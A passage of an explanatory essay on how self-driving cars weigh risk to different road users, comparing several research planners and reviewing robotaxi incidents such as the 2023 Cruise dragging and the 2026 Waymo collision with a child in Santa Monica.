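Risk here means the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would cause. A neural network forecasts each road user's most likely path, with a bell-shaped spread of other possible positions around it. From this forecast, the software calculates the probability that the road user and the car will be in the same place at the same time.

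Harm runs from 0 (no injury) to 1 (the greatest possible injury). It depends mainly on how much the crash changes a road user's speed:

change in A's speed = (B's mass / combined mass) × relative speed

Suppose a 1,500 kg car at 25 mph runs into the back of a cyclist who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle and is riding at 5 metres per second. The cyclist's speed rises by 5.8 metres per second and the car's falls by 0.35. A logistic curve converts each change in speed, along with the area of impact, into a harm score. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted one curve for people in vehicles and another for pedestrians and cyclists, using American crash records of serious injuries.

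The planner therefore accounts for how vulnerable cyclists are as a group. It deliberately leaves out age and sex, partly because of legal bans like those in Germany and the EU. As a result, it assigns the same harm to an 80-year-old and a 30-year-old pedestrian, although the impact is more likely to kill the older one.

The cost of a path then has four parts that concern risk:

- the average risk to everyone the car has detected
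- the average difference in risk between each pair of people
- the greatest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely
- a discount for the risk to people who are responsible for the danger

The planner multiplies each part by a weight, adds the first three and subtracts the discount. It normally also adds penalties for discomfort and slow progress, but leaves both out when it has no valid path left.

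A fifth principle sets a maximum acceptable risk, which must be above zero because a car that accepted no risk would never move. The planner may choose a path that exceeds this limit only if it has no better option. For instance, it would stay behind a cyclist if overtaking exceeded the limit.

### Two paths past a cyclist

Suppose a car has begun to pass a cyclist when another car comes round a bend toward it, and it is too late to drop back. Path A keeps the car in its lane, close to the cyclist. Path B crosses the centre line to leave the cyclist more room. The risks are invented:

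| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to the cyclist | 0.006 | 0.001 |
| Risk to the passenger | 0.0005 | 0.0035 |
| Risk to the oncoming driver | 0 | 0.0035 |
| Total risk | 0.0065 | 0.008 |
| Highest risk to one person | 0.006 | 0.0035 |
| Average difference between two people | 0.004 | 0.0017 |

A planner that minimised total risk would choose path A. One that protected whoever was worst off would choose path B, because it lowers the highest individual risk from 0.006 to 0.0035. A planner designed to treat people equally would also choose path B.

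If the cyclist's risk counts double, the totals become 0.0125 for path A and 0.009 for path B, so minimising total risk also leads to path B. Any weight above 1.3 for the cyclist gives the same result. Two engineers who chose weights of 1.2 and 1.4 would therefore put different people in danger, even with the same road, sensors and forecasts. Better crash data could correct the risk estimates but could not establish which weight is right.

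A setting that looks technical can also contain a moral choice. Geisslinger and colleagues base their protection of the worst-off on the philosopher John Rawls's theory of justice, but they measure it by possible harm and ignore probability. Suppose the cyclist's risk on path A comes from a 1% chance of a collision with a harm of 0.6, and the two risks of 0.0035 on path B come from a 0.5% chance of a head-on collision with a harm of 0.7. The greatest possible harm is then lower on path A, so protecting the worst-off in this way means choosing path A, which reverses the earlier answer.

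Harm without its probability is also far larger than any of the risks, so Geisslinger and colleagues shrink it by raising it to a power, but they do not fix the power. If the first three parts of the cost have equal weights and nobody is responsible for the danger, a power of 10 leads to path A and a power of 20 leads to path B.

The ceiling can determine the choice of path before the planner compares the two. A limit of 0.005 for each person would exclude path A, because the cyclist's risk is too high, and allow path B. A limit of 0.003 would exclude both, and the planner would go back to comparing their risks.

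Some planners use a ranking instead of weights. *Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) describes an earlier method that puts road users in order of priority and reduces the risk to each in turn. If the cyclist came first, this method would choose path B, and under a strict ranking it would do so even if the oncoming driver's risk were ten times as high. With a ranking, no one has to settle whether the cyclist's weight should be 1.2 or 1.4, but the smallest benefit to the cyclist then outweighs any harm to the driver.

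### Discounting the risk to whoever is at fault

Geisslinger and colleagues decide who is responsible for a danger by calculating the area each road user could reach without breaking traffic law or the laws of physics. A pedestrian hit outside that area may count as responsible, and the planner then gives less weight to the pedestrian's risk. If the cyclist in the example had swerved illegally and the planner had halved the weight of the cyclist's risk, the total would be 0.0035 on path A and 0.0075 on path B, which makes the case for passing close to the cyclist much stronger.

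The formula slightly discounts the risk to people in motor vehicles, however well they behave, because the vehicles' mass makes the road more dangerous. If this discount were more than about 23%, total risk would be lower on path B. A discount of that size has the same effect as giving the cyclist a weight of 1.3, even though the formula includes no extra weight for cyclists.

In the opening case, the child who runs out from behind the van may be outside the area that the law allows. The planner could then classify the child as responsible and give less weight to the child's risk. Geisslinger and colleagues defend this discount as fair, and as a way to discourage people from relying on the car to stop when they step out. Neither reason applies to a six-year-old. But the planner does not use age, so it can neither give a child's life more weight nor exempt children from the discount.

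Geisslinger and colleagues accept that a careless pedestrian differs from one who is running for his life, and that the car may not have enough information to tell them apart. They require the discount to be below 100% but leave its size to later research. Their formula also seems to contain a slip, because it divides the total risk, but not the discount, by the number of people. Read literally, with three people present and a discount above a third, the average-risk part of the cost would fall as the danger to the responsible person rose. They write that the planner must never seek to increase that danger for its own sake.

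### What the planner did in simulation

The researchers ran their planner through 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded from real traffic and some written to be dangerous. They left out the responsibility principle because the other road users followed fixed paths and did not react to the car, and they gave the remaining principles equal weights. They compared the planner with a selfish one, which minimised only its own car's risk, and a standard one, which did not account for risk.

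Most risks were close to zero, so they compared the 100 highest for each group:

- For the self-driving car, the ethical planner produced risks similar to the selfish planner's, though somewhat higher.
- For other road users as a whole, the risks were clearly lower than with the selfish planner.
- Pedestrians and cyclists gained most, and by more than the car lost, but they still faced higher risks because a collision would injure them more.

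The simulated accidents are a better test than the calculated risks, which the planner was designed to reduce. Total harm in the accidents followed the same general pattern, except that the ethical and selfish planners caused similar harm to pedestrians and cyclists. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to errors in the risk model and the small number of accidents. Both explanations are plausible, but the study still provides little evidence that the ethical planner would injure fewer of the people it was meant to protect.

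They suggest that society should agree on the weights, but that users may also need some choice over them. These aims conflict. The researchers also warn that passengers have an incentive to prefer cars that put their safety above all else, and that incentive would be stronger for a passenger with a child in the back seat. If each owner could set the weights, the cyclist's risk would depend on whose car was passing.

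### Owing care to everyone

The duty-of-care approach that Gerdes developed with engineers at Ford ranks three rules instead of adding up people's risks. According to *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022), the car must first maintain its duty of care to all road users, then actively avoid harm, and then follow the traffic code. It therefore may not breach its duty to one person to avoid hurting another.

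American courts have accepted that people may break traffic rules to prevent injury. D'Amato and colleagues quote a judge who wrote, in a case about reckless driving on the way to a hospital, that a citizen need not "bleed to death at the altar of the Vehicle Code". They find no such excuse for ordinary speeding. Gerdes told Stanford HAI that some developers think a car should speed when the people around it do, but he sees no legal basis for that. On this view, self-driving cars should be modeled on what the law expects of human drivers rather than on what those drivers usually do.

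In the two-path example, the oncoming driver faces no risk unless the car crosses the line. Path B would involve him in a conflict he had nothing to do with, so the rules favor path A, even though that path leaves the cyclist with the highest risk in the table.

Gerdes's principle of settling a conflict with the person who created it works well when a cyclist swerves in front of the car. But here the cyclist has done nothing wrong, and the car created the danger by starting to overtake. Neither path confines that danger to the car. D'Amato and colleagues would probably reply that a car that followed its duties would have waited behind the cyclist. That is a good reply, and it shows that the duties matter most before an emergency begins.

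Duty-of-care approaches still require numbers. Every overtaking manoeuvre adds a little risk for somebody, so engineers have to decide how much risk counts as a breach of duty. D'Amato and colleagues propose minimum safety margins, such as a following distance that expresses the law's "reasonable and prudent" standard in metres. In *How Duty of Care Defines Society's Top-Level Safety Requirement for Automated Vehicles*, Gerdes accepts that different developers could interpret reasonable care somewhat differently. A margin specifies how much care the car owes each person, but setting one does not require deciding how much one person's injury matters compared with another's.

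Harm calculations can also penalise people for protecting themselves. D'Amato and colleagues cite the philosopher Patrick Lin's example of a car that aims for a cyclist with a helmet because she is more likely to survive than one without. In the two-path example, suppose the cyclist's risk has a weight of 1.5 and a helmet reduces the harm to her by a third. The car would take path A, close to the cyclist, if she wore a helmet, and path B if she didn't. Geisslinger's planner avoids this only because its inputs don't include helmets.

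### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, translates the duty of care into mathematics. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), and the driver-assistance company Mobileye develops it. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, list its rules:

- Do not hit someone from behind.
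- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Right of way is given, not taken.
- Be careful where visibility is limited.
- If you can avoid an accident without causing another, you must.
- To change lanes, you need not wait forever for a perfect gap.

Engineers then turn each rule into a condition that software can check. In simplified form, a safe following distance is:

distance covered before braking + own braking distance − braking distance of the car ahead

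Suppose both cars are travelling at 25 mph. The one behind starts braking after half a second and slows at 6 metres per second squared, while the one ahead slows at 8. The safe distance is then about 8 metres. If the car ahead could stop dead, the safe distance would double to about 16 metres. The RSS researchers reject assuming the worst about what others might do, because it would make driving impossible and because an overly defensive car would confuse other drivers and block traffic.

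RSS aims to show mathematically that there would be no collisions if everyone followed the rules. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the method, explains that the proof assumes other vehicles act responsibly. A child who runs into the road doesn't meet that standard. The rule about limited visibility covers the opening case, but engineers still have to decide how suddenly a child might appear. If they assumed that a child could run out 5 metres ahead from behind any parked van, the car in the earlier braking calculation could never pass a parked van at more than about 17 mph.

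RSS would allow path A if the car kept the minimum sideways distance from the cyclist, and would exclude path B if that path brought the car too close to the oncoming one. If both gaps were too small, the rules would not rank the paths. The fifth rule helps little because it does not specify how likely a second accident has to be. D'Amato and colleagues note that RSS does not specifically address cases where obeying the traffic code conflicts with avoiding harm.

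### Learning to keep risk below a limit

Fixed rules and formulas apply to the situation in front of the car. Li and Okhrin trained a policy that could also learn to stay out of dangerous situations. They call it EthicAR, and it uses reinforcement learning with two separate scores. One rewards ordinary driving goals such as safety and efficiency. The other adds up the risk to all road users, using the same product of probability and harm as Geisslinger and colleagues. The policy has to earn as much reward as it can while keeping the expected risk below a limit:

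objective = driving reward − λ × (expected risk − limit)

The number λ sets how heavily risk counts in training. If the policy exceeds the limit, the training algorithm raises λ, and the policy gives up more speed or comfort to reduce risk. Engineers do not have to guess the right value in advance, as they do in a planner with fixed weights. The algorithm also replays dangerous moments more often, because they are rare in recorded traffic. The policy chooses a target speed and position in the lane, and conventional software turns these into a smooth path.

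Li and Okhrin report that EthicAR reduced risk compared with other methods, without driving worse, in tests on recordings of real traffic that included pedestrians and cyclists. The tests were easier than driving on a real street in one respect, because the software received the recorded future paths of pedestrians and cyclists, with some random error added, instead of having to predict them. It would therefore have had some warning of a child about to run into the road.

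The limit applies to expected risk, so the policy can meet it and still put one person in serious danger. If the limit is an average of 0.002 per encounter, a policy can meet it with a risk of 0.001 in nine encounters and 0.011 in the tenth. A ceiling like Geisslinger's would rule out the tenth if it were set below 0.011. Developers also have to choose the limit and the harm formula, and that moral judgement constrains what the algorithm learns.

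### Supervision by human reasons

A car that follows the traffic code strictly may spend a long time behind a slow cyclist on a road where overtaking is illegal. *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) describes an added layer of software that scores the car's behaviour in such situations between 0 and 1 from the point of view of three people. A policymaker wants the car to stay in its lane, a cyclist wants space and no car close behind for long, and the driver wants to avoid delay. If any score falls below a threshold, the car has to plan again.

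The scores fall exponentially once the car crosses a line or exceeds a time limit. When the car is one metre over the centre line, the policymaker's score is e^−0.2, or 0.82, and it falls below 0.7 at about 1.8 metres. The driver's score falls below 0.7 about 1.8 seconds after the tolerated waiting time runs out. This system can detect when obeying the rule makes things worse for someone, unlike a fixed ban on crossing the line, and engineers can see whose score triggered the new plan. In simulation, the system prompted the car to reconsider paths that served people badly.

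In *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (2025), the same researchers scored four ways of dealing with a cyclist travelling at 5 km/h, with no oncoming traffic. When all three people counted equally, overtaking with the smallest gap scored highest and staying behind scored lowest. The order changed with the weights, as it did on the two paths. The researchers also multiplied each path's score by a balance score, which falls to zero if anyone has no weight. The balance score depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every path and can't change which path scores highest.

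The winning path seems a poor choice for the cyclist, possibly because of how the paths are scored. The cyclist's score falls whenever the car is within a set distance, whether behind or alongside. The driver's score falls only when the car has stayed near the bicycle for too long. A car that dropped well back could therefore satisfy all three people perfectly, although its passenger would arrive just as late.

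Human reasons are also harder to separate than three scores suggest. *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) groups equal treatment and the protection of vulnerable road users under fairness. On the two paths, both reasons could support giving the cyclist more room. But they would conflict if equal treatment meant giving everyone the same safety margin and protection meant giving cyclists a wider one.

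### A driver guided by Confucian cases

In *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving*, Bi, Ma and colleagues (2026) give a language model moral guidance in words and examples instead of numbers. They used software to extract key ideas from 131 Confucian classics, then reduced these by hand to ten principles, including benevolence, propriety, moderation and courage. They also assembled 135 driving cases, which a language model drafted and people checked. Each case contains a traffic situation, the relevant principles, reasoning and an action.

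While driving, the system finds the three cases whose traffic most resembles the current scene, based on where the vehicles are and where they will be one second later. The language model reads those cases and chooses one of five actions: move left, move right, speed up, slow down or carry on. Unlike a fixed rule, which gives the same answer wherever it applies, this system can use examples to decide when moderation means slowing down and when courage means changing lanes.

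Bi and colleagues tested it on a simulated motorway. A run succeeded if the car drove for 30 simulated seconds without a collision. The table compares the full system with two others that also used retrieved cases. One had no philosophy in its cases, and the other had general instructions to drive conservatively in place of the philosophy.

| Successful runs | Light traffic | Medium traffic | Dense traffic |
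|---|---|---|---|
| Confucian principles and cases | 93% | 86% | 72% |
| Cases without philosophy | 85.5% | 77% | 67% |
| Cases with instructions to be cautious | 93% | 76% | 55% |

The principles seem to have helped, though with 200 runs in each condition, the five-point gap in dense traffic could easily be due to chance. In light traffic, telling the model to be cautious worked just as well but made the car much slower. The Confucian system was also somewhat slower than the one without philosophy.

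Even the best system crashed in 28% of half-minute drives in dense traffic. It took about 20 seconds to make each decision, enough time for a car at 25 mph to travel more than 220 metres. The simulation paused during each decision. The scenes contained only vehicles, so the experiment did not test benevolence toward a cyclist or a child.

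## What cars have done when they struck someone

Engineers design the planners above to prevent collisions or make them less severe. A car also has to respond after it hits somebody, and the wrong response can hurt that person more than the impact did. Four incidents in California between 2023 and 2026 show how driverless taxis have behaved before and after hitting, or nearly hitting, a person or an animal, but they don't show how often such things happen. Waymo's cars have 68% fewer crashes than human drivers, according to an insurance institute's study reported in Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026), but cars that crash less often on average can still respond to a particular event in a way that hardly any attentive person would.

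### What a driver owes after a collision

A driver who injures someone generally has a legal duty to stop at once, stay at the scene, identify herself, and give or call for help. She also needs to find out whom or what she has hit before she moves the car again, and she may have to infer this from a bump and a shout. Pulling over to clear the lane is considerate if she has clipped a bollard, but it could kill a person who is under the car.

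Many people fail at the first of these duties. In recent years, roughly a fifth to a quarter of pedestrian deaths in the United States have come from crashes in which a driver fled. The share is harder to establish for less serious collisions because many are never reported to the police. A driverless car can easily do better, since software does not panic or fear arrest.

The other duties are harder to automate, and a company has to divide them between the car and its staff. The car can stop and stay there. It has to use its sensors to work out what happened, perhaps with help from a remote worker who can look through the cameras and call an ambulance. If the car is empty, nobody from the company is there to help the injured person. Imitation learning helps little with these duties, because much of what a good driver does after a crash happens outside the car.

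### How a woman came to be in front of a Cruise car

On the night of 2 October 2023, a car operated by Cruise, then General Motors' driverless taxi company, hit a woman at a junction in San Francisco. It was the most serious collision in Cruise's history. Cruise (2024) gave California's utilities regulator two reports it had commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what the company told officials, and the engineering consultancy Exponent examined what the car did. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the two reports' timelines and drew safety lessons that neither had covered. Times in the table are in seconds from the moment the car hit the woman.

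| Seconds | What happened |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | She steps into the crossing against the signal. The Cruise car is accelerating toward her at about 5.5 mph. |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane. The car has reached about 13.5 mph. |
| −4.7 | She stops in the next lane because oncoming traffic blocks her way. |
| −2.9 | A Nissan in that lane hits her at about 22 mph without braking. |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it. The car is doing 18.4 mph. |
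| −0.25 | The Cruise car begins to brake and steer right. |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph. |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her. |
| 1.78 | It stops. |
| 1.83 | It starts moving again. |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest about 20 feet further on, with her underneath. |

The car kept accelerating while the woman crossed its lane because the software correctly predicted that she would be out of the lane by the time the car arrived. Koopman objects that a driver who speeds up toward someone in a crossing has less time to react if something goes wrong, and that the car may have broken a California rule requiring drivers to take care and slow down there. The software had also predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it checked them only for conflicts with the car's path, so the danger in the next lane did not affect its plan. After the Nissan hit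 her, the software tracked her only intermittently.

Exponent concluded that a reasonable driver would probably have hit her too. It allowed 2 to 3 seconds from the moment the Nissan struck her for a driver to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. The conclusion is fair for most drivers in that range. But Exponent also calculated that the car could have stopped in time if it had started braking 0.78 seconds before the impact. A driver who took 2 seconds to respond would have braked 0.9 seconds before the impact, so the quickest drivers might have narrowly missed her. The software could have missed her by braking as soon as she landed in the car's lane.

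Koopman complains that the Exponent report keeps changing what it compares the car with. The report treats the car as a superior machine when the car relies on its prediction that the crossing will be clear, but as a limited one when it loses track of a woman a few feet away. When the car brakes late, the report compares it with a human driver who could not have braked sooner. He has a point, because companies promote these cars partly for having sensors and reaction times that no person has.

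### Why the car moved again

The car detected that it had hit something. To choose a response, the software had to determine which part of the car had taken the impact, which it did using its tracking of nearby objects just before contact. By then the woman was lying so close to the car that the lidar sensors could detect little more than a raised leg, bent toward the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car instead of in front of it and classified the collision as a side impact.

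A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop. The software treated a side impact as less serious and made the car pull over to the outermost lane before stopping. The car was already in that lane, but its map had the lane's edge labelled wrongly, so the software did not accept the spot as a place to stop. The car set off again a twentieth of a second after coming to a halt and dragged her at up to 7.7 mph.

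The left-hand camera showed her feet and lower legs the whole time, but the software detected them only briefly and did not recognise what they were. Her body then resisted the car's motion so strongly that one wheel spun. The car stopped because the software interpreted the mismatch between the wheels as a loss of driving ability. Quinn Emanuel found that the car might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

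Giving pedestrians a higher moral weight would not have changed any of this. When choosing how to respond to a collision, Cruise's software already treated every object that was not a vehicle as a vulnerable road user, including objects it could not identify. But it did not infer that a person who had been in front of the car just before an impact, and could no longer be seen, might be under it. Exponent accepted that an alert driver would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without checking. The car did not recognise what had happened well enough to take care afterwards. The Nissan's driver fled, which was worse in a different way, so even here "as a person would" has to mean as a responsible person would.

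Pulling over was meant to be the safe choice. Its goal is what engineers call a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that a car should reach when it cannot continue its trip. Koopman notes that, despite the name, the definition does not guarantee the lowest possible risk. He suspects Cruise was also responding to criticism of earlier incidents in which its cars had stopped and blocked traffic.

He proposes that after a collision, a car should not move until it is clear where every vulnerable person is, including anyone who may be underneath, and that it should briefly wait for a remote worker to look. Cruise's remote staff were connected within about five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over by then. One of them had seen the woman on the bonnet and could hear the bumps. A short wait would have given them a chance to keep the car still. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles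 that November to install software that would keep a car stationary after a similar collision.

Staying still can also be dangerous, as it was when a Waymo stopped beyond a motorway ramp near the Golden Gate Bridge. A rule could cover both events by requiring the car to clear the lane unless it has hit something that might be a person. The rule would need good collision detection, and traffic behind the stopped car would still endanger some injured people. But human drivers face the same difficulty, and they usually get out to look.

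### Getting help, and giving an account

As far as Koopman could find, the Cruise staff did not call the emergency services, but a passer-by called about two minutes after the impact. Emergency workers were on the scene by 9:37 p.m., eight minutes after the impact, and used the car's communication link to ask the remote staff not to move it. Koopman recommends that remote workers routinely call for help whenever they have reason to think someone is hurt, which requires no advance in artificial intelligence.

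A driver also has to account for what she did, and with a driverless car that duty falls on the company. The law firm Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials the next day. Cruise played its full video, or tried to, but in three meetings a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing it properly. Cruise staff did not point out what it showed. The firm found no evidence that Cruise intended to mislead regulators, although it interviewed only the company's side. Journalists saw a version of the video that left out the dragging.

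California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, citing the company's failure to disclose the car's second movement. The company's conduct afterwards contributed as much to the suspension as the car's behaviour did. The woman survived and received a settlement of roughly $10 million, and General Motors closed Cruise in December 2024, according to Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026).

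### The child in Santa Monica

The Waymo collision in January 2026 mainly tested how cautiously the car was driving beforehand, because it had only a moment to respond once the child appeared. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal body that investigates serious transport accidents, published preliminary facts in March. According to its *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school at about 8:30 a.m. and was driving away empty. It turned left at a stop sign onto a street where five vehicles were queuing in the opposite direction.

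A nine-year-old girl got out of the last of those vehicles, walked to its front, and ran across the road through the gap behind a large SUV. The Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision* reported that police said she was outside the marked crossing and away from the crossing guard. The Waymo hit her near its right headlight. She had come from the car's left, so she must have been almost past it, and a car that arrived a fraction of a second later might have missed her.

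Waymo handled the aftermath far better than Cruise had in San Francisco. The car stopped almost immediately and stayed there. The girl got up and walked to the kerb. A Waymo remote worker in Michigan called 911, and only later directed the car to the side of the road, where it waited for the police. This case was easier because the girl's injuries were much less serious and she was in plain view, but the car and the remote worker did carry out the duties that Cruise's had not.

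Waymo said that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive driver in the same situation would have hit the girl at about 14 mph, while its car hit her at under 6 mph. The energy of an impact rises with the square of the speed, so an impact at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14 mph. The claim is hard to verify because Waymo had not released a video, as The Robot Report pointed out. The NTSB's account confirms the 17 mph but doesn't give the speed at impact.

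The two figures imply a small difference in timing. At a braking rate of 8 metres per second squared, a car doing 17 mph needs about 3.2 metres to slow to 6 mph and 1.2 metres to slow to 14. Waymo's claim therefore implies that its software began braking two metres, or about a quarter of a second, before the model driver would have. That is plausible for a machine whose sensors were already pointing at the gap.

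### Whether the car should have been slower

Waymo's model driver starts at the same speed as the software, but federal investigators raised the comparison with a parent who knew the school and might have been going more slowly. In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had used "appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time, with young pedestrians nearby. The agency planned to examine how Waymo's software is supposed to behave in and around school zones.

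The speed limit does not show whether the car was going slowly because of the school. The car had been going 17 mph, which is 8 mph below the limit where the collision happened, but a 15 mph zone had ended only about 40 feet earlier, or 1.6 seconds at that speed. The car had also just turned from a stop sign and might not have finished accelerating, so its low speed may have had nothing to do with the school.

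Waymo's figures allow a rough estimate of what a different speed would have changed. Suppose that the model driver responds 0.63 seconds after the girl appears, the shortest time in Waymo's equation for rear-end conflicts, and that driver and software both brake at 8 metres per second squared. For the driver to hit her at 14 mph, she must have appeared about 6 metres before the point of impact. For the car to hit her at 6 mph, the software must have started braking after about 0.37 seconds. The same distances and response times then give these results:

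| Speed on approach | Impact speed, Waymo's software | Impact speed, model driver |
|---|---|---|
| 13 mph | Stops in time | Just stops in time |
| 15 mph | Stops in time | 9 mph |
| 17 mph | 6 mph | 14 mph |
| 25 mph | 22 mph | 25 mph |

If the software had kept to 15 mph for another two seconds, the car would have stopped before reaching the girl. An ordinary attentive driver doing 13 mph would also have stopped, despite slower reactions. Driving 100 metres past the school at 13 mph instead of 17 adds about four seconds to a trip. The stopping estimates are based on two numbers from Waymo and ignore the extra time a slower car would have given the girl to get across, which would strengthen the case for slowing down.

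The last row supports Waymo, however, because a driver going at the legal limit would have hit her before touching the brake. Riggs, a University of San Francisco academic quoted in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, similarly argued that Waymo's cars obey the speed limit, unlike many people in school zones, and that a faster collision would have been much worse. Waymo's car was probably safer than a typical driver on that street but less cautious than the best drivers.

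The car could have taken the extra caution without software that can tell a child from an adult. Its map could include the school, its clock showed that lessons were about to begin, and it had just let out a passenger at the gate. A row of cars queuing outside a school in the morning is a good reason to expect a child to step out from between them. Most drivers can work this out without seeing a child, though many still don't slow down.

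### Where the investigations stand

In September 2026 the NTSB was still investigating every aspect of the collision and had not determined a probable cause. Its published summary does not say that the system responded within its programmed capabilities, although *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary*, on the local site Santa Monica Next, reported that the board had emphasised this.

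NHTSA does not appear to have announced an outcome either. For its investigation, it asked Waymo how often each car had driven through a school zone and how often it had picked up or dropped off passengers in one. The agency could use those numbers to estimate how often such a collision happens per trip through a school zone.

On 9 November the agency opened another inquiry into whether Waymo's December 2025 recall had stopped its cars from passing school buses with flashing lights. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents happened after November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished updating its cars, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). In one case in Austin, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a pupil was crossing. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received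 no citations since March. The article mentioned the Santa Monica investigation but gave no result.

### The cat under the car

In late 2025 a Waymo car in San Francisco killed a neighbourhood cat called KitKat. According to the Los Angeles Times, video showed the cat lingering under the stationary car for several seconds before the car pulled away and crushed him. A woman was crouching beside the car, trying to coax him out. Critics said a human driver would easily have noticed that something was wrong.

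The case tested whether the car could recognize a hidden hazard from a person's behavior. The car's sensors may have had no view of the cat, but they could probably have detected the woman. People rarely crouch next to a stopped car and reach toward its underside, and when they do, they usually have a reason. Suppose something alive is under one stopped car in 10,000. Suppose also that someone crouches beside the car half the time when something is there, and one time in 10,000 when nothing is. These figures are invented, but under them, seeing a crouching person raises the chance that something is underneath from 0.01% to about 33%. Waiting would be sensible even if the chance were far lower, since it would take a few seconds.

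The software has to treat the woman's behaviour as evidence about something it cannot see. If it treated her only as an obstacle, it would check that she was out of the car's path and that the gap beside her was wide enough, and then move off. Cruise's software would have had to make the same kind of inference about a woman who vanished from view. Both cars were stationary, and moving off was the harmful act, so there was time for slower reasoning or to ask remote staff.

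Human drivers also run over cats, and the critics may be too generous to them. A driver might not have seen a woman crouching below the window, but she could have knocked on the glass or shouted, and most drivers would have waited. In an empty taxi, there is no obvious person for a bystander to warn. Developers could train a car to respond to a knock or a raised hand, which might be among the more useful things to teach it because the bystander can see what the car cannot.

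Both Waymo and Tesla have responded to concern about animals. Jones (2025) reported in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* that the deaths of pets led Waymo to publish more about its safety design. That design includes a slower model for reasoning about what other road users will do, which might detect a cue like the crouching woman, though there seems to be no published test of this.

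Tesla stopped its Austin taxis at 11 p.m. while it worked on avoiding pets that are hard to see at night, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026). Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, gave the example of "grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark". Better cameras would help with that problem, but not when a cat is already under the car.

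### The toddler in the crossing

On a Friday morning in late August 2026, Ben Fisher was crossing a street in San Francisco's Noe Valley with his two-year-old daughter when she fell. He said a Waymo that had been waiting at a stop sign was moving into the junction, so he rushed forward with her pushchair and put himself between her and the car. *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that the car stopped about 13 feet away. Fisher thought his daughter could easily have died. Waymo said that the car had stopped before he pushed the pushchair in front of it, and that its sensors had detected them both.

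The two accounts conflict over when the car stopped, and no public evidence settles that. They are closer on whether it would have hit her. A car that has just left a stop sign at 10 mph needs a little over a metre to stop once it brakes hard, much less than 13 feet (about four metres). Fisher said that the car seemed to have detected them and was displaying a signal that it would yield to pedestrians. Understandably, he did not wait to find out whether it would.

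The stopping distance does not settle whether the car should have waited longer before setting off. A careful driver may wait until a toddler on a crossing has reached the far kerb, because small children fall over and turn back. If Fisher is right, the car set off as soon as its path seemed likely to be clear. Cruise's car had relied on a similar prediction when it accelerated toward the woman in the crossing, and that limited prediction was accurate. Vulnerability weighting would support waiting longer for a two-year-old than for an adult, though a car could simply wait for everyone to leave the crossing.

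A driver can also show the father that she has seen him by looking at him, lifting her hands from the wheel or waving him across. The Waymo had a display for this purpose, but it did not reassure the father, who had a second or two to decide whether to trust it. Waymo said it was still working on how its cars communicate their movements to pedestrians. Even if the car would have stopped, its behaviour led him to step in front of it, and in heavier traffic that could have hurt him.

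## Whether human responses are the right model

Investigators and critics mostly judged the cars in those incidents against a careful human driver. That standard works well when a careful driver would clearly have done better, for instance by checking under the Cruise car before moving it. It is harder to defend where human responses are partial, hurried or prejudiced, and philosophers disagree about which human responses a car should copy.

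### A parent's permission

One argument for letting a car favour the child in the back seat runs as follows:

1. A parent may give more weight to her own child's safety than to a stranger's.
2. If a person may do something herself, she may have a machine do it for her.
3. A parent's car may therefore give more weight to her child's safety than to a stranger's.

The first premise is true only within limits. Most people would accept a parent pulling her own child out of a river before someone else's, but far fewer would accept her pushing another child in to save her own. A parent who buys a better child seat or drives more slowly with her child in the car puts nobody else at risk. But if she steers toward the cyclist in the opening case, she endangers someone who was safe, which is closer to pushing a child into the river.

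A defender of partiality can reply that the law already allows for it to some extent. Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, argue that a driver who kills a pedestrian to save her own life can often plead necessity, provided she did not cause the danger. They suggest that this defence is less controversial for someone protecting family than for someone protecting strangers. On this view, a parent should not lose that defence by switching to a self-driving car.

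The second premise depends on the car's relationship to the family inside it. If the car is the owner's agent, it should carry out her choices within the law. That seems right for speed, comfort and route, which mostly affect her, but it is much less convincing for the risk to a cyclist, who never agreed to let her decide.

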